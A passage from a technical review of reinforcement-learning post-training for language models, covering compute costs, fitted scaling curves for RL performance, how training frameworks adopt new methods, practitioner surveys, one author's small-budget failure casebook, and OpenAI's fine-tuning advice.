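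Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) measured similar waits in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, running several open models on coding tasks. In one run on 256 H200s, the training GPUs waited 74% of the time. In another, the system started more responses than it needed so that it wouldn't have to wait for the slowest, and it discarded 60% of those it started. Operation counts based only on the responses used for training would leave out the computation spent on the discarded ones.

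In the first stage of CantoneseLLM v2's reinforcement learning, the answer checker took about 11 seconds to compute rewards over 150 steps. A learned reward model would take longer, so these figures probably understate the time RLHF would take on equally long responses, though chat responses are usually much shorter.

### Why headline costs are not comparable

Olmo 3 alone can have three different price tags:

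- The 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to evaluation, which comes to $2.75 million.
- The final runs for all the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models took 1.49 million GPU-hours, or $2.97 million.
- Adding experiments and failed runs brings the total to 8.34 million GPU-hours, or $16.7 million. This still leaves out 4.9 million hours on AMD hardware to generate training data.

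Development made up 82% of the H100 time, and the share varied by stage. Across all the Olmo 3 models, the final reinforcement-learning runs took 59 times as many GPU-hours as the final DPO runs. Including development lowers the ratio to 21, because the team tried many versions of DPO for each one it kept. Comparing only final runs therefore overstates how much GPU time a team saves by choosing DPO, although the saving remains large.

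Failed attempts can add noticeably to the compute used in small projects too. In CantoneseLLM v2's reinforcement learning, they took 775 GPU-hours, which adds 46% to the figure in the table. The total for the Indic model leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. It also counts time inconsistently, because one pre-training stage includes cluster startup and fault recovery.

Shares of total GPU-hours are also hard to compare. Tuning took less than 2% of the total for EngGPT2, which its developers pre-trained themselves. Reinforcement learning alone took 84% for CantoneseLLM v2, excluding failures, but its team continued training existing models. DeepSeek's 100,000 GPU-hours cover R1-Zero, not the later stages that produced R1.

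Even two figures for the same model may refer to different runs. The Olmo team reports that all tuning of the original 32-billion-parameter Think model took about nine days. The team then continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. Morrison and colleagues report 95,900 GPU-hours, which equals almost 18 days on 224 GPUs, so either the original run used more than 224 GPUs or the figure includes part of the extension.

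### How performance grows with compute

Khatri and colleagues provide what a technical report usually lacks, a set of long runs that differ in one choice at a time. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The reward was $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve:

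$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and less predictably.

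In the longest run, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Power laws are the usual choice for pre-training, but one fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, whereas the run levelled off at around 65%.

The table gives some of the fitted values for their final recipe, ScaleRL. The last two columns, calculated from the formula, show how much of the possible gain each run had achieved.

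| Setting | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ | $B$ | Ceiling $A$ | Gain by 8,000 GPU-hours | Gain by 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (768 responses per batch) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 2,048 responses per batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 37% | 93% |
| Longer responses (up to 32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 34% | 94% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 74% | 98% |

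A short test can therefore favour the wrong setting. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has nearly finished improving, while the large-batch run has a higher ceiling but has made little more than a third of its possible gain. Extra compute eventually adds very little, though. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours takes the large-batch run from 93% to 98% of its possible gain, which adds at most about 3 points to the pass rate.

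### What changed the ceiling and what changed the speed

Larger models, longer responses and larger batches all raised the ceiling. In the original baseline, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing the mismatch between generation and training, and replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it substantially.

CISPO caps the importance ratio and uses it as a fixed weight, so tokens that PPO's clipping would exclude still contribute to the update. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed the best performance that training could reach. Changing GSPO's clipping limit also made little difference, but some GSPO runs diverged, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't help on Scout.

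Khatri and colleagues conclude that loss averaging, advantage normalisation, the choice of prompts and length penalties mostly affect speed, but their own results are less clear-cut. Permanently dropping prompts that the model solved at least 90% of the time raised the performance ceiling in one test. They describe PipelineRL's continuous weight updates as a gain in speed in the main text, but say in an appendix that the updates also raise the ceiling.

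The distinction also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe, reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within about 0.02 of one another, the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. Even going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77. This is likely because several of the changes prevent the same instabilities, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

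These longer tests are more convincing than the early ones, which lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The original baseline became unstable at about that point, so its estimated ceiling comes from a short stretch of training just beforehand. In the unstable runs, 10–15% of responses typically hit the length limit, so this share is a useful warning sign of instability.

The same curve may not describe RLHF. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with basic PPO, the reward model's scores kept rising but people didn't rate the responses as better, so a curve fitted to such scores could predict progress that people wouldn't see. A comparable study of RLHF would need to collect ratings from humans or an independent judge at each point on the curve, and to vary the KL penalty, which these runs left out.

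### What closed developers disclose

Closed developers' public statements give some idea of scale but little about algorithms. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI as reporting a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3, and xAI as reporting a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These ratios don't give the GPU-hours, the type of reward or the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues also say OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1.

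Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs made up 10–23% of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies. Olmo 3's share is similar at 18%, although it was calculated from measured GPU-hours. The estimate suggests that the cost of a closed developer's final run would also greatly understate its total costs, but it doesn't separate tuning from pre-training.

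A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it trained the model. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, but Pan found no detail in OpenAI's report about which of the common reinforcement-learning methods it used. Chen and colleagues write that most open-weight models use some form of GRPO, but their claim doesn't cover closed models. A developer that doesn't mention PPO, DPO or human preference data may have stopped using them, or may still use them without disclosing it.

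## What practitioners say and adopt, compared with published benchmarks

Most teams that tune models never publish a technical report, so we have to learn what they do from other sources. Surveys record which methods people say they use, and the code of training frameworks shows which methods they support. Personal accounts describe what went wrong for one person on particular hardware. None of these sources tests whether one method beats another, so they complement benchmarks but can't replace them.

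### Surveys of AI engineers

Barr Yaron, an investment partner at the venture-capital firm Amplify Partners, runs a yearly survey of people who build products with AI. About 500 people answered the survey for *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), many of them from the audience of the conference where Yaron first presented the results, and 41% said they fine-tuned models. When asked an open-ended question about their techniques, 40% of the fine-tuners named LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen model at lower precision. Supervised fine-tuning was the most common core method. Some named DPO or reinforcement fine-tuning, but Yaron gives no percentages for either.

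If everyone answered both questions, the 40% is about 82 people, or 16% of the sample. This is probably an undercount, because people leave things out of open-ended answers. For example, someone who ran DPO with LoRA might have named only one of them.

*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) is based on just over 1,000 responses to a survey that Yaron ran in 2026 with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Notion, Amplify and Vercel report that 80% of respondents used prompting to adapt a model's behaviour, 49% used retrieval, 26% used fine-tuning and 22% used reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure could include use of a provider's tuning service as well as a team's own GRPO runs. The survey also found that 48% of respondents had no fine-tuning pipeline.

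The drop from 41% to 26% doesn't show that fine-tuning declined, because the two surveys drew separate samples. In 2025, researchers and research engineers fine-tuned far more than anyone else. In 2026, they made up 4% of respondents, or about 42 people, while founders and chief technology officers made up 23%. About 68% of respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. With 1,000 responses, the random error on the 26% is less than 3 percentage points, but a larger sample wouldn't correct for bias in who chose to answer.

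Yaron invests in companies that sell tools to AI engineers. This gives little reason to distort the share who use LoRA, but it may explain why the 2026 survey covered which system components teams build or buy and not which training algorithm they use. The published figures also need checking, because Notion's page puts the use of open-weight models at 54% and Amplify Partners puts it at 45%. The higher figure adds the 37% who use such models unmodified to the 17% who fine-tune them, so it double-counts people who do both.

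No public survey appears to ask practitioners directly which RLHF algorithm they use. Despite its title, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reviews developers' recipes rather than polling practitioners. Evidence about individual practice is mostly anecdotal. For example, *How to read an RL framework without believing its README* (2026), a blog post about training agents, describes the training algorithm as "usually something called GRPO".

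### What training frameworks include

Pan measured adoption by tracing the code history of seven open-source frameworks: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. Pan started with 6,939 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 1,598 proposed a general training method, not tied to a single application. Pan counted a method as included once an implementation reached a framework's main branch, the shared version of the code.

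Only 37 of the 1,598 papers (2.3%) had a method in at least one framework. Seven had a method in three or more frameworks, and one had a method that runs by default with no other setting changed. Frameworks usually added methods quickly, a median of 30 days after the first public version. GSPO reached TRL in three days and four other frameworks within a week.

The number of papers grew much faster than the number of methods frameworks adopted. Pan grouped papers by quarter and counted those whose method was adopted by a framework within 180 days. That count stayed between 5 and 7 while the number of new methods per quarter rose from 72 to 386, so the share adopted fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

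Intake looks less flat when Pan counts methods by the date a framework first added them. The count rose from 3 in the first quarter of 2025 to 10 in the fourth, and was 9 in the first quarter of 2026. The early counts are low partly because the study excludes papers from before 2025, which left few to add at first.

Pan also compared the 31 included papers from 2025 with 150 papers from the same year that no framework had included:

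| Trait of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a policy of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage, model or system component | 26% | 53% |
| Had an industry author | 90% | 64% |
| Set out to fix a training failure | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |
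| Reported compute | 19% | 29% |

The first row, applied to Pan's totals for 2025, implies that frameworks included about 15% of papers with large policies and 3% of the rest. This may be because large runs provide better evidence, or because the teams that can afford them are better known. The gap remained when Pan removed papers from companies that maintain the frameworks.

The second row is less certain. It rests on 9 of 31 included papers, and Pan chose it from about a dozen traits because the difference was large. The p-value of 0.004 would be borderline after correcting for that many comparisons.

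### Availability is not use or merit

A framework's code shows that a method is available, but not how many people use it or how well it works for them. Pan also read reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Six reported using at least one of the 13 recent methods that three or more frameworks include. Together, those six named eight of the methods, most often token-level loss averaging, which appeared in three reports. None of the 13 reports mentioned using REINFORCE++, which five frameworks include, and only one mentioned using GSPO, which all seven include. The report on Qwen3, the model associated with GSPO, was outside Pan's selection. Only four of the 13 reports named one of the seven frameworks as the training system, so the frameworks' code is also an incomplete guide to what large developers run.

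Maintainers don't necessarily test a method's benefits before adding it. Pan examined 88 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) that added recent methods to the frameworks. Only 26 showed training results, and reviewers asked for results in 17. Reviewers mostly raised concerns about design, tests and documentation. GSPO took three days to reach TRL, which also left little time for independent replication.

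Benchmarks do seem to influence some adoption decisions. TRL added CISPO, one of the losses that did well in Khatri and colleagues' long runs, in a commit named after their study. Support for the same method can also differ between frameworks. TRL added an experimental DPPO trainer and later removed it, while verl still offers DPPO.

A method's absence from the frameworks does not mean that maintainers judged it to be poor. Of the 1,561 methods that no framework included, 1,500 had no matching record in the frameworks' public discussions, and maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12. Authors or users opened 28 pull requests for methods that were not included. Seventeen of these were still open, with a median age of 196 days, and 13 of the 17 had no reply from anyone who had previously merged code into the framework.

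Pan's 2.3% doesn't cover DPO and its variants. DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO all appeared in 2023 or 2024, before the study's window, and Pan labelled newer papers on offline preference training separately and left them out of the 1,598. The study also left out general fine-tuning tools such as LlamaFactory and Unsloth, which many teams that use DPO may well work with. Each has more than 75,000 stars on GitHub, compared with about 24,000 for verl, though stars are only a rough sign of interest.

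### Failures that users report

Pan searched the frameworks' 7,075 issues and discussions since January 2025 for training failures and found 48 reports. In 23 of them, training collapsed or diverged and the user named no cause. In another 12, the user named the mismatch between generation and training probabilities as the cause, which fits the collapses that Qi and colleagues and Thinking Machines produced in controlled tests.

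Researchers concentrate on different problems from the ones users report. Of the 1,598 general methods, 218 address sparse rewards and 156 address a loss of diversity, judging by the paper abstracts, but no user report named either problem. This doesn't show that researchers are solving the wrong problems, because users post issues mainly when they suspect a software fault, and a model that rarely finds a correct answer isn't one. Sparse rewards or a loss of diversity may also have caused some of the 23 unexplained collapses.

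The 48 reports are a minimum. Pan selected 648 threads by keyword and read their titles and opening posts, then checked a random sample of 250 others and found no failures. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%, or as many as 77 missed reports across the roughly 6,400 threads outside the keyword search.

### One author's experience on a small budget

Large developers and framework maintainers see different problems from someone with one or two GPUs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes runs on 40 GB A100s and 80 GB H100s in a casebook organised around what failed. It reports one author's experience with verifiable rewards, on tasks such as mathematics, web search and software repair.

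In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar problem with a learned reward, so it probably affects RLHF too. Verma suggests checking each component of the reward separately and reading the model's responses. If the reward stays at zero, the first things to check are the code that extracts the answer and whether responses to the same prompt receive different rewards. If a faster generation setting changes the outputs, Verma advises comparing its token probabilities with those from ordinary 16-bit generation.

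Another failure came from evaluating on too few samples. Verma ranked models on 36 samples, and the order changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500, so two equally good models could easily appear 10 points apart on the smaller test.

Verma had the most trouble with entropy when training a search agent. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it collapsed at step 30. When this happens, the policy gives nearly the same response every time, so GRPO has few differences to learn from. DAPO's higher clipping limit, which all seven of Pan's frameworks include, wasn't enough to fix it. Verma had more success with Clip-Cov, a method included only in verl that limits updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. This is a single case, but it shows why the number of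 frameworks that include a method is a poor guide to whether it will solve a particular problem.

### A provider's advice

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) is a guide for developers who tune the company's models through its API. It matches methods to tasks:

| Method | Recommended for | Not recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Format, tone, complex instructions | New knowledge, subjective quality |
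| DPO | Tone, politeness and other preferences | Entirely new tasks, tasks without clear preferences |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Complex tasks with measurable feedback | Tasks where the model has no initial skill |

The advice on reinforcement fine-tuning in OpenAI's guide would fit GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group in which every response fails. But OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm its service uses, so the guide doesn't help a team choose between PPO and GRPO.

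OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred responses before DPO. It says this converges faster and gives better results, but provides no measurements, and its worked example goes straight to DPO. The example uses 500 synthetic pairs, 400 of them for training, although OpenAI says DPO generally benefits from thousands to tens of thousands. GPT-4.1 mini wrote both responses in each pair, with one prompt asking for enthusiasm and another for terseness. DPO then trains the same model to adopt a tone it could already produce when prompted. The example is a reasonable demonstration of the software, but it isn't evidence that 500 pairs are enough for a harder preference.

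The $\beta$ settings are inconsistent too. OpenAI calls a value of around 1 a sensible starting point, but the code uses 0.1. To give the preferred response an implicit reward 2 points higher than the rejected one's, the two log-ratios must differ by 2 when $\beta=1$ and by 20 when $\beta=0.1$. The lower value therefore allows much larger changes from the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results with even lower values, though on smaller open models, so $\beta$ is worth testing when following the guide.

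### Comparing practice with benchmarks

| Topic | Practice | Benchmarks | Relation | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Most surveyed engineers use prompting, and included methods often make small changes to the loss | DPO achieved 78% of PPO's gain in far less time | Agreement | Simple methods take less time, although benchmarks don't measure engineers' time |
| PPO's difficulty | OpenAI presents DPO as a way to avoid complex reinforcement learning | Basic PPO can do badly, but tuned PPO can beat DPO | Partial conflict | Scale: small teams can afford fewer tuning runs |
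| DPO variants | OpenAI's guide covers only DPO, and Pan's study excludes the variants | Well-tuned pairwise losses often score about the same | Different questions | Missing measurements: nobody has counted which variants teams use |
| Data quality | OpenAI advises careful, consistent preference data | Changing the dataset mattered more than changing from DPO to PPO | Agreement | Incentives: providers benefit from an easy first example, which may explain the 500 synthetic pairs |
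| Evaluation | 61% of surveyed engineers review outputs by hand, and 13% use public benchmarks | Model judges and fixed test sets allow comparisons across methods | Different questions | Product teams want to know whether their own application works |

A simpler method can be the better choice even when it scores slightly lower, because it can save engineering time. At an assumed $100 an hour, a week of an engineer's time costs $4,000, which is more than the cost of three of the PPO runs on mathematics (about $1,160 each at the earlier rate). If PPO took a week longer to get working, a benchmark that reported only GPU-hours would leave out most of the expense.

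Because PPO is difficult to use, small teams have more reason to avoid it than large teams do. Spangher and colleagues say its complexity and inefficiency led researchers to look for simpler methods, and none of the 163 chapter titles in Verma's casebook mentions PPO. But it remains widely available, and Pan lists it in six of the seven frameworks, all except TRL. Many teams that moved to GRPO also use answer checkers, so their choice is weak evidence about whether GRPO or PPO works better with a learned reward.

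OpenAI's guide says that preferences should be consistent, so a dataset that ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. Pooled human judgements can't always meet this condition, as the three-person example in the first section shows. The guide doesn't cover whether the responses should come from the model being tuned, although Kutalev and Markoff's results and Tang and colleagues' experiments both suggest that this helps.

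A team that manually reviews a few dozen outputs can catch failures such as the empty answers in Oh and colleagues' runs, but it can't tell whether SimPO is slightly better than DPO for its product. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 comparisons, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.
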